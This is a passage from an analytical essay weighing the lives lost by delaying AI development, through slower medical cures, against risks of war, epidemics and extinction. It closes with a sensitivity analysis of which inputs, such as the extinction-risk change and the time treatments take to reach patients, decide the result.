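On the milder assumptions, the harms equal less than half a per cent of the 5.9 million deaths from delay, and only about a quarter of the 80,000 in the slow-trials case. On the harsher assumptions, the harms total almost 5.9 million deaths, but more than nine-tenths of these come from nuclear war. Without it, the total is about 400,000, which exceeds the deaths from delay only if trials stay slow or AI's medical effect is very small. A one-percentage-point risk of an epidemic that killed 400 million people would mean four million expected deaths, nearly as many as from nuclear war.

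Without extinction, faster development probably saves lives over the decade, unless trials delay the cures or the race noticeably raises the risk of a very large war or epidemic. The war row could also have the opposite sign, since a delay by one country alone might make war more likely. A delay that only moves a danger to a later year doesn't prevent it.

Job losses matter somewhat more when measured in life-years. If each of the 5.9 million patients would have gained ten years, a one-year delay would lose 59 million life-years. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that losing a job shortens a worker's life by 1.5 years, so the delay would have to prevent about 39 million job losses to offset that. This seems unlikely within a decade, though not impossible if AI replaces workers worldwide.

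### Which inputs decide the answer

The most important input is how much a year's delay changes the risk of extinction, and people disagree even about whether delay raises or lowers it. Barnett thinks delay would hardly lower the risk. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that turned up, and he believes the same is happening with AI. A commenter replied that learning by adapting is harder when the technology changes very fast. Accidents with the technologies Barnett cites also left people alive to learn from them, which extinction would not.

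In Gan's scenario, where full speed carries a 75% risk, a 12-month pause for safety research at the start can lower that risk by 60 percentage points. If safety research yields nothing, rules that limit the computing power for building stronger models raise the risk by 5.4 points, equivalent to about 440 million deaths. A plain pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company accumulates chips and then passes through the later stages faster, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. All of these changes, up or down, are far larger than 0.07 points.

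Small modelling choices can change the conclusion too. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model. An August 2025 update reported that the original code had found a local optimum instead of the best overall solution, and that the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

The next most important inputs are the share of deaths that AI could prevent and the time its treatments take to reach patients. Depending on these two inputs, the estimated deaths from a year's delay range from 80,000 to 59 million. They determine the answer for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny, but matter little to anyone who thinks a year's work could cut that risk by a full percentage point.

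Several disputed numbers have little effect on the result. Using Piper's figure of 150,000 deaths a day would lower the break-even in the main example from 0.072 points to 0.063, and counting ten billion people, as the forum post does, would lower it to 0.059. Ten times as much pollution from data centres would change it by about 0.0001 points.
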